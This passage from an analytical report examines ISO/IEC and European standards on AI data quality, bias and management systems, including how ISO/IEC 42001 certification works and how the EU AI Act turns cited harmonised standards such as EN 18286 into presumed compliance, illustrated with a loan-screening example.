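| Record completeness | Records with no gaps | 920/1,000 | 0.920 |
| Syntactic accuracy | Valid entries for employment status | 950/980 | 0.969 |

The bank could truthfully describe this table as 98%, 94% or 92% complete, so a reader needs to know which measure it used.

The syntactic accuracy score also depends on the bank's list of permitted values. Suppose 40 of the 950 valid entries read "parental leave". If the list omits that status, the score falls to 910/980, or 0.929, although the data haven't changed. If 100 people recorded as "employed" were really self-employed, the score would stay the same, because "employed" is a permitted value. A separate measure, semantic accuracy (Acc-I-2), counts such errors, but to use it the bank needs a way to find out people's actual employment status.

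### What the scores leave out

Suppose 50 of the 60 missing incomes belong to women. Income completeness is then 200/250, or 0.80, for women and 740/750, or 0.99, for men. The overall score of 0.94 doesn't show this gap, and a tool trained on the table would have less information about how women's incomes relate to repayment. The bank could calculate the ratio separately for each group, but the formula doesn't require it to.

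Other problems would remain even if every cell were filled in correctly. The table contains only people who received loans, so it doesn't show whether the applicants whom loan officers rejected would have repaid. If those officers were prejudiced, their decisions have shaped the data without making any entry inaccurate. Accurate postcodes may still closely track ethnicity. A recorded default may mean different things for different groups, which is a form of label bias.

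The bank must also decide whether to use these data at all, and whether a ratio of 0.94 is good enough. Even at the same ratio, a missing income might matter little in a study of average loan sizes but a great deal in a decision to refuse someone credit.

### Deciding that a value is accurate

Jung and colleagues write that organisations hardly use the ISO measures because the standards don't specify how to implement them. For the measure Acc-I-1, a company must count the accurate values, but the standard doesn't explain how to recognise one. In their view, this moves the problem to another level without solving it.

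The omission is fairly reasonable, because valid postcodes and valid diagnoses follow different rules, and no international committee could write rules for every column in every database. The official summary of ISO/IEC 25024 in BSI's British edition, *Measurement of data quality* (2015), therefore encourages users to refine the measures if necessary. As a result, two companies can both follow the standard and produce scores that nobody can meaningfully compare.

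Jung and colleagues sorted the measures in both standards by what a computer would need to calculate them. Their list has 66 entries, counting each measure they matched across the two standards only once.

| What the measure needs | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Only the data | 27 | Value completeness, record completeness |
| A parameter, learned from clean data or set by an expert | 22 | Syntactic accuracy, semantic accuracy, relevance |
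| Human judgment, so that software cannot calculate it | 17 | Representativeness, identifiability, understandability |

The EU's AI Act requires data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, complete and free of errors. Software can easily count gaps in the data, and it can look for errors if someone supplies a reference. Jung and colleagues leave it to experts to judge whether the data represent the right people, although they suggest that large language models might eventually help. The six measures of balance they list need only the data, but all of them concern properties of images, such as brightness and resolution, and would be of no use for a table of loans.

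For 20 of the measures, Jung and colleagues wrote software that learns the missing rules from a clean reference dataset. They tested it by deliberately corrupting a 1,000-row hospital dataset that researchers often use for such work. When they introduced typing errors into half the entries of the affected columns, the syntactic accuracy score fell by 0.49. When they instead replaced entries with other values from the same column, it fell by only 0.004, because the wrong values were all permitted. As with "employed" in the loan example, a table can be full of false statements and still get a high syntactic score.

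A version of semantic accuracy that used a language model did much better on the swapped values, falling by 0.57. But based on Jung and colleagues' timings, it would need about two weeks to check 41 million New York taxi records, whereas each of the other measures they timed took less than two minutes.

One ISO measure, "risk of data inconsistency", improved as the data got worse. It is based on how many values in a column are unique, which makes sense for account numbers but not for job titles. Typing errors create new unique values, so they improved the score. A company that reported this score would mislead its readers even though it had applied the standard's formula correctly.

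A second experiment gives some evidence that data quality scores are useful warnings. Jung and colleagues trained a model to predict which patients would fall, using 745,380 synthetic patient records, and then added errors to the test records. As the error rate rose from zero to 50%, several quality scores fell, and so did the model's ability to rank patients by risk, from 0.879 to 0.776 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

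However, the researchers chose the errors themselves, and real errors may follow other patterns. They also measured the model's performance over all patients together. One of their simulated faults removed nursing assessments for certain age groups, and an overall figure doesn't show whether predictions were worse for those patients than for everyone else.

Jung and colleagues acknowledge that learning rules from clean data has another weakness, because the software reproduces any omissions and errors in its reference file. For example, it will treat "parental leave" as an error if nobody in the bank's file is on parental leave, and it will accept a wrong value if the file contains it.

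### What the bias documents ask of developers

The scores above concern data, while ISO/IEC TR 24027, *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), covers the whole life of a system. It defines bias neutrally, as a systematic difference in how a system treats certain objects, people or groups. A tool needs some bias in this sense to work at all. "Unwanted" bias can come from people's assumptions, from data or from engineering decisions. For example, software that favours CVs with years of continuous employment disadvantages carers returning to work.

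TR 24027 leaves fairness undefined, on the grounds that it varies with culture, generation, place and political opinion. It also says that stakeholders can have legitimate priorities that no design will reconcile, and advises developers to state those priorities so that they can choose suitable metrics. The contents page lists several metrics, including equalized odds, demographic parity and predictive equality, which are variants of the error-rate and selection-rate comparisons discussed earlier. As a Technical Report, TR 24027 cannot require anyone to use any of them or to reach a particular score. It remains in use, and Singapore Standards issued it as a national reference document in 2026.

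ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), or TS 12791, builds on TR 24027 and goes further. It applies to tools that sort cases into categories or predict a number, and it does contain requirements, which ISO documents mark with the word "shall". Among other things, an organisation must:

- identify stakeholders throughout development and, if it deploys or operates the system, consider the people about whom the system makes decisions;
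- document and evaluate unwanted bias in its data sources and in how it selected and collected the data;
- use representative test data;
- assess and treat the risks of unwanted bias, and consider at-risk groups even where the data don't identify their members;
- document its reasons for choosing the model's input features.

A supplier, such as a company selling a lending tool to a bank, must also tell its customer about features of the system that could affect unwanted bias, subject to legal limits. If it withholds any of this information, it must disclose and justify the extent of what it withholds.

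Data-quality and bias standards make substantial demands. A bank that used postcodes and had identified a bias risk would have to consider whether the postcodes stand in for ethnicity. Where appropriate, a bank would also have to evaluate gaps and inaccuracies in its data for each relevant group, and would then probably notice if most of the missing incomes were women's.

The clause on acceptance criteria requires the organisation to choose its own tolerances for "functional correctness", meaning the degree to which the system gives correct results, before evaluating the system. The clause sets no threshold and prescribes no fairness metric. The organisation must justify its criteria in writing and make them testable. If correctness differs between groups, it must inform relevant stakeholders and explain the difference.

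The tool in the earlier example, which wrongly flagged 14.7% of reliable applicants in group A and 3.8% in group B, could pass if the developer set a maximum false positive rate of 15%. The developer would still have to disclose a difference in correctness, but could perhaps interpret correctness as overall accuracy, which was 84% for group A and 95% for group B. Readers could tell from those figures that the tool works less well for group A, but not how much more often it wrongly flags reliable applicants there.

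The rule that tolerances must be set first is valuable because a developer that has already seen the results can choose a limit the tool happens to meet. TS 12791 also requires the organisation to declare which stakeholders took part in the decision, and those stakeholders to indicate whether they are satisfied with how the system operates. The clause doesn't require them to be satisfied, and it doesn't specify what happens if they aren't.

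So TS 12791 mostly governs how an organisation reaches and records its decisions about bias. The requirement for representative test data comes closest to a condition on the result, but it applies to the data, and the document defines representativeness as a qualitative assessment. An organisation could meet all the requirements listed above and still deploy a tool that many applicants would consider unfair, though it would find it much harder to do so unknowingly.

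### The European texts

CEN and CENELEC's overview of data governance, TR 18115, links these international documents to EU law, including the General Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act's articles on data and on accuracy. It compares the quality characteristics in ISO/IEC 25012, ISO/IEC 5259-2 and an older ISO series, and describes how Italy and Spain manage public data. It is meant to promote a common language and, like TR 24027, adds no requirements of its own.

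In May 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted Part 2 of the ISO/IEC 5259 series as a European standard without changing the text. Adoption alone doesn't make it a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

Two European drafts are meant to contain requirements. CEN-CENELEC's *Quality and governance of datasets in AI* (prEN 18284) covers how to design, collect and prepare datasets. According to its abstract, it defines metrics and methods for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, terms that closely follow the wording of the AI Act. The project page for a document of the same title from DIN, the German standards body, gives September 2024 as the start of work and lists the document number as planned.

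The other draft, prEN 18283, is CEN-CENELEC's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, a set of slides by the working group's convenor, Davenport, includes an outline of the draft from June 2025. He wrote "help welcomed" beside the heading on measures of bias and asked for more input on dataset governance. In 2026, Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, still listed the draft as under development.

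The abstract of the bias draft refers to bias that is unwanted by the provider and the deployer "according to their specification". In the loan example, the software company and the bank would decide which differences between applicants count as unwanted, and a refused applicant might object to a difference that neither had specified. The abstract says the draft includes this kind of bias but doesn't say the draft is limited to it, so the final text may also cover bias that other people have reason to object to.

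### The case for these standards

In *ISO/IEC Standards and Design of an Artificial Intelligence System*, Simonetta and Paoletti (2024) argue that poor data lead to poor decisions and that data quality is critical for avoiding biased results. They recommend combining ISO/IEC 25012 with ISO's standard on risk management, so that an organisation looks for incomplete or unbalanced training data and treats them as a risk of discrimination. They don't compare organisations that do this with organisations that don't, but the mechanism is plausible, because an organisation has to measure a gap in its data before it can correct it.

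Common terms are probably the most certain benefit. Researchers have proposed more than 200 dimensions of data quality, and Jung and colleagues report that the definitions differ considerably between sources. Even the data-checking tools that are popular on GitHub run checks that don't correspond neatly to any agreed set of dimensions. With the ISO names, a bank can at least require a supplier to report record completeness rather than value completeness. Jung and colleagues could write their software because the standards had already defined what to count, although they had to work out how to count it.

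The standards also encourage organisations to record where data came from. The 5259 series defines provenance to include when and where a dataset originated, how it was derived, and who has owned it. If most of the missing incomes came from one branch with a badly designed form, an investigator could use such a record to find that branch, and the bank might be able to recover the missing figures.

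Jung and colleagues cite a study in which Gualo and colleagues used the older standards, ISO/IEC 25012 and 25024, to assess data in three organisations. They concluded that the organisations benefited from assessment and certification. The slowest step was working out the rules that each organisation's data should satisfy, which the standards had left open. Much of the benefit may come from this step, because staff have to discuss what a valid record looks like and whether the list should include parental leave.

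## What management and ethics-process standards require, compared with ethics frameworks

While the data-quality and bias standards apply to particular datasets and tools, ISO/IEC 42001 applies to the organisation that builds or uses them. It was published in December 2023, and Dhiman notes in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) that it was the first international standard to set requirements for an AI management system. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces its text unchanged. The title of SIST's Slovenian edition, *Information technology* (2026), shows that it is now also a European standard, although the European bodies are preparing a separate quality-management standard, EN 18286, to support the AI Act.

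### ISO/IEC 42001 clause by clause

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. ISO's standards on quality management and information security use the same clause numbers and much of the same wording, so a company that already follows either one can extend its procedures to AI. The table applies the clauses to the company in the earlier example, which sells banks a tool for screening loan applicants.

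| Clause | What the organisation must do | What the loan-software company might do |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Identify the people and issues that matter to its AI, decide which expectations to address, and set the scope | List banks, regulators and loan applicants; limit the scope to its credit-scoring team |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | Commit to fair lending tools and appoint a head of AI risk |
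| 6. Planning | Set risk criteria and objectives, plan the risk and impact assessments, and choose controls | Decide how large a gap in error rates to accept |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and records | Train developers in bias testing |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the assessments and apply the controls | Reassess the tool before each major update |
| 9. Evaluation | Monitor performance, run internal audits, and have top management review the system | Ask staff from another team to check the records |
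| 10. Improvement | Correct any failure to meet a requirement, and look for its cause | Retrain the tool after it exceeds the company's own limit |

Most of the decisions that affect loan applicants fall under clause 6.

### How a company decides that a risk is acceptable

The company first sets criteria for which risks are acceptable. It then identifies risks, assesses how they could affect the company, individuals and societies, estimates how likely they are where it can, and compares the results with its criteria. Next it decides how to treat the risks that need it. Designated managers must approve the treatment plan and accept whatever risk remains.

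ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't contain the criteria themselves. The tool described earlier had a false positive rate 10.9 percentage points higher for group A than for group B. If the company's limit is 12 points, the risk is acceptable and the tool can go on sale. If the limit is 5 points, the company has to address the gap. Both limits are compatible with the standard, provided the company also meets its legal obligations.

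Clause 6 also requires an impact assessment, so the company must consider the applicants too. This assessment must cover how the tool's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies, and it must take account of the place and setting in which banks will use the tool. The risk assessment alone might miss some of these effects, since it covers risks that help or hinder the company's own AI objectives. For example, wrongly refusing reliable applicants may cost the company very little if banks keep buying the tool, but the company must still record that harm in the impact assessment.

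The company must "consider" the results in its risk assessment, but it doesn't have to change the tool. It must also document the results, and it decides who else, if anyone, sees them.

### The 38 controls

Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls, which are measures that keep a risk at its current level or change it. The company selects the controls it needs, checks its selection against Annex A, and produces a "statement of applicability" that explains which controls it has included and left out. It may leave out a control if its own risk assessment finds the control unnecessary.

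Of the 38 controls, 25 instruct the organisation to document something, such as its data sources, its design decisions or the results of its impact assessments. Only three come close to setting a condition on the AI system, its data or its use:

- the organisation must ensure that "appropriate requirements" are met before deployment;
- the data must meet the organisation's data-quality requirements;
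- people must use the system in line with its intended uses and documentation.

In each case the organisation or its supplier writes the condition.

Annex B, which gives guidance on the controls, goes into much more detail about ethics. It recommends considering the particular needs of children, elderly people, disabled people and workers. It raises the question of whether an AI system could prevent people from getting loans or make loans easier to get. It recommends choosing acceptable values for each performance metric with the help of domain experts and an analysis of what the people concerned expect. A company that followed all of this would probably notice the gap between groups A and B and have to think about it. But the company only has to consider the guidance, and it doesn't have to explain why it set any of it aside.

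### Guidance on impact and risk

Two further documents help with the assessments. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on when to carry out an impact assessment, what to cover and how to record it. ISO/IEC 23894, from 2023, covers risk management. *ISO/IEC standardization of AI*, a summary by the research centre NorwAI, describes ISO/IEC 23894 as following the structure of ISO 31000, the general guidelines on risk, and adding material on AI-related objectives, sources of risk and the stages of a system's life. The summary was written while ISO/IEC 23894 was still a draft.

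Both documents offer guidance, so a company can't get a certificate for following them as it can for ISO/IEC 42001. They may still influence audits, because an audit team must collectively know both documents and TR 24027, the report on bias. An auditor who has read them can ask better questions about an impact assessment, but she can't fail a company just for departing from them.

### What an auditor examines

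The company has to audit itself at planned intervals and choose auditors so that the process stays objective and impartial. If it wants a certificate, an outside certifier then audits it in two stages, broadly to check first whether the management system is ready for a full audit and then whether the company follows it in practice. According to Dhiman, a certificate is typically valid for three years, with a yearly audit to check that the company has maintained the system. A fuller audit takes place before renewal.

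ISO/IEC 42006, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025), sets the rules for certifiers. An auditor needs at least four years of work experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year related to AI, and 24 hours of audit training. Until the end of 2027, an auditor can qualify to lead an AI audit by taking part in three information-security audits instead of three AI audits. The audit team must know the relevant law and the client's industry, including good practice on trustworthy AI. The rules don't require anyone trained in ethics or social science.

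At the loan-software company, the auditors would look for the AI policy, the risk criteria, the two assessments, the statement of applicability and the records of internal audits, and for evidence that staff work as these documents describe. They could report a failure if the company had never assessed the effects on applicants, or had sold a tool that exceeded the company's own limit without dealing with the problem. They would have much less basis for objecting to a 12-point limit merely because they considered it unfair.

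Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client will withhold any information because it is confidential, and ISO/IEC 42006 gives source code and raw data as examples. If the certifier decides it can't do an adequate audit without that information, the audit has to wait until the client arranges access. This is a sensible safeguard, but a company can still hold a valid certificate when no auditor has looked at its code or data. One requirement does concern the people affected. The audit team must be able to trace signs of incidents that seriously harmed someone back to the part of the management system that failed.

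Certifiers must also be impartial. They may not advise their certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and they may not carry out a client's internal audits, whatever those audits are called. In India, for example, the accreditation board NABCB checks this with a checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). For each requirement, the certifier names the document that addresses it, and the board's assessors review the answer and mark compliance as yes or no.

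### What the certificate attests

According to ISMS-AC's *Overview of the AIMS conformity assessment scheme*, which describes certification in Japan, a certificate means only that the organisation has established, implemented and continuously maintained an AI management system in accordance with ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate applies to the organisation, and only to the part within the scope it chose.

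ISO/IEC 42006 makes this limit explicit by requiring every certificate to state that it "does not authorize the labelling of products, processes and services". The loan-software company may therefore describe its management system as certified but may not put a certification mark on its tool. To do that, it would need a separate product certification scheme, in which the management certificate could serve as one piece of evidence. The insurance rules also distinguish the management system from the product. Certifiers must have cover for damage that results from failures to comply with ISO/IEC 42001, and a note adds that "this is not product liability".

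The certificate must also identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. A bank that wants to know what the certificate covers can ask for that statement. The bank would learn which controls the company left out, but not necessarily the company's risk criteria.

### IEEE 7000: from values to requirements

IEEE 7000, published in 2021, is a process standard for engineers. It begins with a planned system and the values of the people it will affect, while ISO/IEC 42001 begins with an organisation and its objectives. Researchers have tried the IEEE 7000 process on real projects.

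The team first describes how the system will work and identifies whom it will affect, including people who never use it. For the lending tool, that means loan officers and applicants, and perhaps families who depend on a loan and neighbourhoods with few banks.

The team then asks these people, or their representatives, what matters to them. The questions draw on three ethical traditions. Utilitarian questions concern the system's benefits and harms. Questions from virtue ethics concern its effects on people's character, such as whether loan officers would stop exercising judgment. Questions about duty concern the principles people feel bound to uphold. If a refused applicant says the worst part was that nobody listened to her, the team might record this under the value of respect.

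The team then groups the values and ranks them by priority, with the organisation's leaders involved. In this case they might rank fairness first, respect second and speed third.

Finally, the team turns the values into requirements. Respect might become a requirement that every refused applicant can speak within five working days to someone with the power to reverse the decision. Engineers would then turn this into software features, such as a queue for appeals and a record of the reasons for each refusal. They document each link so that a reviewer can trace the appeals queue back to the value of respect, and can also check whether any feature was built to serve that value.

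This is probably the standards' most direct answer to Mittelstadt's complaint that principles don't imply specific requirements. The requirement still doesn't follow logically from the value, but someone has written down how they got from one to the other, so others can challenge it.

The weak point is the choice of participants. A team that interviewed only bankers might rank speed first and never hear about respect, yet every requirement would still trace back to a value that somebody held. The ranking has a similar problem, because documenting it shows what the organisation decided but gives an applicant no reason to accept it.

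### Whose values the standards adopt

ISO and IEC have also published a document about ethics itself, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Overview of ethical and societal concerns* (TR 24368, 2022). Like TR 24027, it is a Technical Report without requirements, and according to its scope clause, it "is not intended to advocate for any specific set of values".

Ethics is hard to specify. Calling an AI system "honest" means something only if a mechanism puts honesty into practice. Dignity is hard to quantify, and considerations such as pollution and truthfulness are hard to weigh against each other. Rules such as equality of opportunity can fail when people apply them across very different settings. Even principles grouped under the same theme can contradict each other.

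Unlike TR 24027, it defines fairness. Treatment, behaviour or outcomes are fair if they respect established facts and "societal norms and beliefs", and don't result from favouritism or unjust discrimination. An engineer would struggle to test a tool against this definition, because "unjust" leaves open most of what people disagree about. A society's norms may also be prejudiced. A note adds that fairness is not the same as a lack of bias, because bias doesn't always lead to unfairness and unfairness can have other causes. If this is right, measuring bias could not show that a system is fair.

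The best-known remark in ISO/IEC TR 24368 is that AI can have serious social consequences "even if it performs flawlessly from a technical perspective". In the published text, the remark describes what may happen if developers fail to consider context, scope and risks. NorwAI's summary of a pre-publication version presents it as a general warning, without that condition. ISO/IEC TR 24368 therefore supports the view that technical quality is not enough for an ethical outcome. It doesn't support the stronger view that ethical review makes no difference, and it evidently assumes that such review would help.

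Standards bodies have since become somewhat less neutral. In December 2025, ISO, IEC and the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU) issued the Seoul Statement on AI standards. ITPro's *Technical standards bodies hope to deliver AI success with ethical development practices* reports its four principles: standards should address social as well as technical matters; the bodies should better understand how standards and human rights interact; a wider range of people should help develop and apply standards; and the public and private sectors should cooperate more closely on building AI skills and capacity.

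Seizo Onoe of the ITU described standards as "technical tools to uphold the principles we want to live by". That description is hard to reconcile with a document that advocates no values, unless human rights count as common ground that doesn't need advocating. The statement sets a direction for future work but changes no existing requirement, and its sponsors did not present it as a guarantee. Philippe Metzger, who heads the IEC, said at the launch that "standards don't solve everything".

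### The seven EU requirements compared with the standards

The seven requirements of the European Commission's expert group are a useful test because many writers on trustworthy AI have adopted them. The table compares them with ISO/IEC 42001 and, for bias, with TS 12791. "Procedure" means the organisation must do something, though it can omit individual Annex A controls if it gives a reason. "Guidance" means it may disregard the advice. "Result" would mean the system must reach a stated condition.

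| EU requirement | What the standards demand | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Annex B suggests human reviewers with authority to override the system; no control in Annex A mentions human oversight | Guidance |
| Technical robustness and safety | Define tests and criteria, ensure that appropriate requirements are met before deployment, monitor the system in use | Procedure, with a result that the organisation defines |
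| Privacy and data governance | Record where data came from and how staff prepared them; ensure that data meet the organisation's quality requirements | Procedure, with a result that the organisation defines; mostly guidance on privacy |
| Transparency | Give users the necessary information; keep logs while the system is in use | Procedure |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Assess effects on individuals and groups; under TS 12791, evaluate bias and justify the chosen tolerances | Procedure |
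| Societal and environmental well-being | Assess and document effects on society; Annex B mentions energy use and emissions | Procedure for society, guidance on the environment |
| Accountability | Assign responsibilities, provide ways to report concerns and harm, run audits, correct failures | Procedure |

None of the seven has a result that the standard itself fixes. Where the table mentions a result, the organisation supplies the content.

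ISO/IEC 42001 and the expert group also use similar terms for requirements that match only loosely. The standard requires that users receive information about the lending tool, but those users are most obviously the banks. Whether an applicant learns that software assessed her depends on what the company and the bank decide or the law requires. Under accountability, the expert group wanted people to have accessible redress when a system treats them unjustly. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a way for outsiders to report harm, but none of its controls entitles them to an explanation, a second decision or compensation.

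The comparison is a little unfair to the standards, because the EU guidelines don't quantify their aims either. An organisation can also add its own controls, and a team using IEEE 7000 could derive strict requirements from any of the guidelines' seven aims if the people it consulted raised that aim.

### Principles without a measure

Some of these gaps exist because nobody has a good way to measure the principle, most clearly with dignity, autonomy and the health of a democracy. An organisation can count things that seem related to these principles, but the counts are easy to misread. If loan officers override 2% of the tool's recommendations, the tool may be very good or the officers may have stopped thinking about its recommendations, and the figure alone doesn't show which. The requirement derived from respect in the IEEE 7000 example has the same limitation, because a bank could hear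 every appeal within five days and reject them all without considering them.

No measure covers whether a system's purpose is legitimate. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to consider the intended purpose of its AI systems, and Annex B recommends recording the reasons for developing each one. The lender in the earlier example, which looked for people likely to accept unaffordable loans, could do both. ISO/IEC TR 24368 goes further and lists defining applications that the organisation will not pursue as an example of good practice, but the document contains no requirements.

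In other cases a measure exists, but the standards leave it optional. A company could report how many people complained about its tool, how long they waited for an answer, and how often the complaint changed the decision. It could publish error rates for each group, or the electricity its system uses. It could test whether refused applicants understand the explanations they receive, and Annex B suggests evaluating whether people subject to decisions can interpret the system's outputs. A future edition could require any of these without settling a philosophical dispute. The committee would still have to agree, and some companies would presumably object to the cost or the publicity.

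### Workable ethics or paperwork

Supporters of these standards can argue that they turn moral principles into specific tasks. An employee can't work out what to do from the principle "be accountable" alone. A standard can require a company to name the person responsible for a lending tool, open a channel for complaints and investigate failures, and an auditor can check whether the company has done so.

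Several passages in ISO/IEC 42001 support this reading. It defines performance to include the results of using AI systems as well as those of the management system, so a company that checked only whether its forms were complete would be misapplying it. The company must verify that its risk treatments are effective and revise them if they aren't. One definition includes a warning that controls may not always have their intended effect. A "requirement" can be an expectation that is "generally implied" by common practice, so an auditor could argue that some failures count even though the company never wrote a rule against them.

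Critics can reply that the standards replace a moral aim with paperwork. The aim was for lenders to treat applicants fairly, but the auditor finds a policy on fairness, a process for assessing it and a record of the assessment. The 25 controls on documentation support this criticism. According to the introduction, a conforming organisation can "generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability", which is different from acting responsibly. If monitoring shows that controls aren't achieving their intended results, the company has to consider corrective action. It has a firmer duty to act when it breaches a requirement, but harm to an applicant is not in itself a breach. The company also decides which expectations of affected people its management system will address, which weakens the argument from implied requirements.

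Both readings seem partly right. The standards do reasonably well at keeping a company consistent with its own commitments. This is useful because a company that has promised to limit a gap to 5 points must then measure the gap and respond if it is larger. But the standards do little to determine what the company commits to. In fairness to the standards, the EU guidelines bind nobody on their own, and their checklist is a self-assessment, so a company that merely endorses them may produce neither fair outcomes nor any records. Paperwork replaces the moral aim only when customers or regulators accept the certificate as proof that the aim has been met.

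Suppose two companies sell lending tools and both hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. One accepts a gap of up to 2 percentage points in false positive rates between groups, and the other accepts up to 12. Their policies, assessments and audit records could look almost identical, and their certificates would carry the same wording. A bank could tell the companies apart by comparing their risk criteria and test results, but the standard doesn't require either company to publish these.

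## How European law turns standards into presumed compliance

A company can advertise that it follows ISO/IEC 42001, but EU regulators don't have to accept this as proof that it complies with the law. Under the AI Act, a harmonised European standard has a stronger legal effect once the European Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal, a step known as citation. Regulators must then presume that a system which follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

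### From the AI Act to the Official Journal

The Act takes this mechanism from EU product-safety law, as *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains. Since 1985, EU legislators have often limited product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards bodies, the European Commission wrote in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman.

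The AI Act's essential requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, policing and assessing creditworthiness. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on lifts and medical devices, under which an AI component can also count as high-risk. The loan-screening tool in the earlier examples would fall under Annex III.

Articles 9 to 15 contain the essential requirements, which cover risk management, data, documentation, logs, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 also requires providers to have a quality management system. Much of the wording is loose. For example, Davis and Schmidt (2025) explain in *Standardised bias?* that Article 10 requires providers to examine possible sources of bias in their data and to take steps against certain biases, but leaves much of the technical detail to standard-setting.

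The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for this detail in May 2023, before the Act was final. In June 2025 it replaced that request with M/613, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). The new request calls for standards that help to eliminate or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Where applicable, the standards must include test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria". CEN and CENELEC may base them on ISO or IEC texts only if those texts are compatible with the Act's definitions and objectives and with the EU's values.

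The joint committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Each draft then normally goes to a public enquiry, where anyone interested can comment, and to a formal vote of the national standards bodies. The Commission reviews the finished text before deciding whether to cite it. According to ETSI's *OJEU CITATION EC CHECKLIST*, the Commission may cite a standard only if it "actually satisfies the relevant legal requirements".

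For AI, the Commission's own staff carry out this review, using criteria it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Among other things, the text should leave no room for arbitrary choices and tests should be reproducible. In February 2025, officials applied the criteria to all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail and with how the standards fitted together. The Commission also considered using ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17, but decided against it because "risk" means different things in the standard and the Act, and their management systems have different objectives.

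### How far the presumption reaches

The EU AI Act's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables* grants the presumption of compliance only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". A provider that follows a standard on logging is therefore presumed to meet the logging requirements, but not the requirements on biased data. M/613 requires each harmonised standard to describe which legal requirements it covers and how far. By convention, this description appears in Annex ZA.

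The limit also means that the presumption applies only to the AI Act. A refused applicant who believes a bank discriminated against her can still rely on equality law, and the bank can't rebut her claim merely by citing a harmonised standard.

Within its limits, the presumption helps a provider. Suppose a regulator suspects that the loan tool's training data include too few women. If no cited standard exists, the provider has to explain why it considers its data "sufficiently representative", and the regulator may disagree. If the provider has followed a cited standard on datasets, the regulator has to presume that the data comply unless it can show why they don't.

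As a fallback, Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications", which carry the same presumption, if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that don't comply with the request or "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns". The Commission may do this only if it has not already cited a harmonised standard on the subject and doesn't expect to within a reasonable period. The fallback is therefore mainly for subjects that have no cited standard. If the Commission had already cited a standard and later found it weak on fundamental rights, it would apparently have to withdraw the citation before writing its own specifications.

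CEN and CENELEC missed M/613's deadline of 31 August 2025, which satisfied one of the grounds for adopting common specifications. The Commission nevertheless told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for them at that stage. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. Common specifications would still require a choice between fairness metrics, but Commission officials would make it, and they answer to elected institutions in a way that a standards committee does not.

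### EN 18286, the first standard for the Act

According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks new regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, a standard on quality management systems, on 12 July 2026, and the Official Journal published the Commission's decision citing it on 14 October. The standard is for organisations in any sector that put high-risk AI systems on the market or into service, according to its catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*.

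EN 18286 supports Article 17, which requires a provider to have written policies and procedures for designing and testing its systems, managing data and risks, monitoring systems after sale, reporting serious incidents, keeping records and assigning responsibility. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes the standard as a framework for governance, control over a system's life cycle, documentation and consistency. It is a management system standard, like ISO/IEC 42001, but written to support a legal duty.

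A second announcement, CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), adds that EN 18286 addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. Following the standard does not create a presumption that a company meets the Act's requirements on all four. A quality management system needs procedures for each subject, but having those procedures is different from meeting the requirements, and M/613 includes requests for separate standards on each one. Anything that Annex ZA of EN 18286 marks as not covered is outside the presumption, even if it is discussed at length in the body of the standard.

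Suppose the loan-software company follows EN 18286 and has a procedure for testing its tool, a person responsible for the results and a system for handling complaints from banks. A regulator would presume that these arrangements meet Article 17. It would not have to presume that the training data meet Article 10 or that the tool is accurate enough for Article 15, let alone that the tool is fair to every group of applicants. The difference between a system and a product has mattered in medical devices, where the French maker of the PIP breast implants had a certified quality system while it was filling implants with industrial silicone.

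Even the presumption of compliance with Article 17 is slightly uncertain in law. Article 40 grants the presumption for the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's third chapter, but Article 17 is in Section 3. In 2026, legislators added a sentence to Article 40 that mentions a "presumption of conformity" with both sections, but only in connection with future standards that would help companies comply with the Act and product-safety laws together. The Commission presumably reads Article 40 as covering Article 17, since it cited EN 18286, but a court could disagree.

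EN 18286 also fits oddly with one of the Commission's own review criteria, under which a standard should set requirements for a product's design and properties, not for a company's competence or resources. This is probably because Article 17 itself regulates the company. But the criterion suggests that the Commission normally wants harmonised standards to cover the product, and the AI standards that do so have taken longer.

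When CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286, the rest of the series was still in preparation. It is meant to cover risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment, and it includes drafts on datasets and bias. The parts most relevant to how applicants are treated are therefore among those still missing. CEN-CENELEC writes that EN 18286 means stronger safeguards for consumers against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI. Nobody can yet check whether this is right, because the legal duties the standard supports don't apply until December 2027.

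### Late standards and a later law

The delays led to changes in both the drafting procedure and the Act.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission makes its first request for AI standards |
| 23 June 2025 | The Commission issues M/613, with a deadline of 31 August 2025 |
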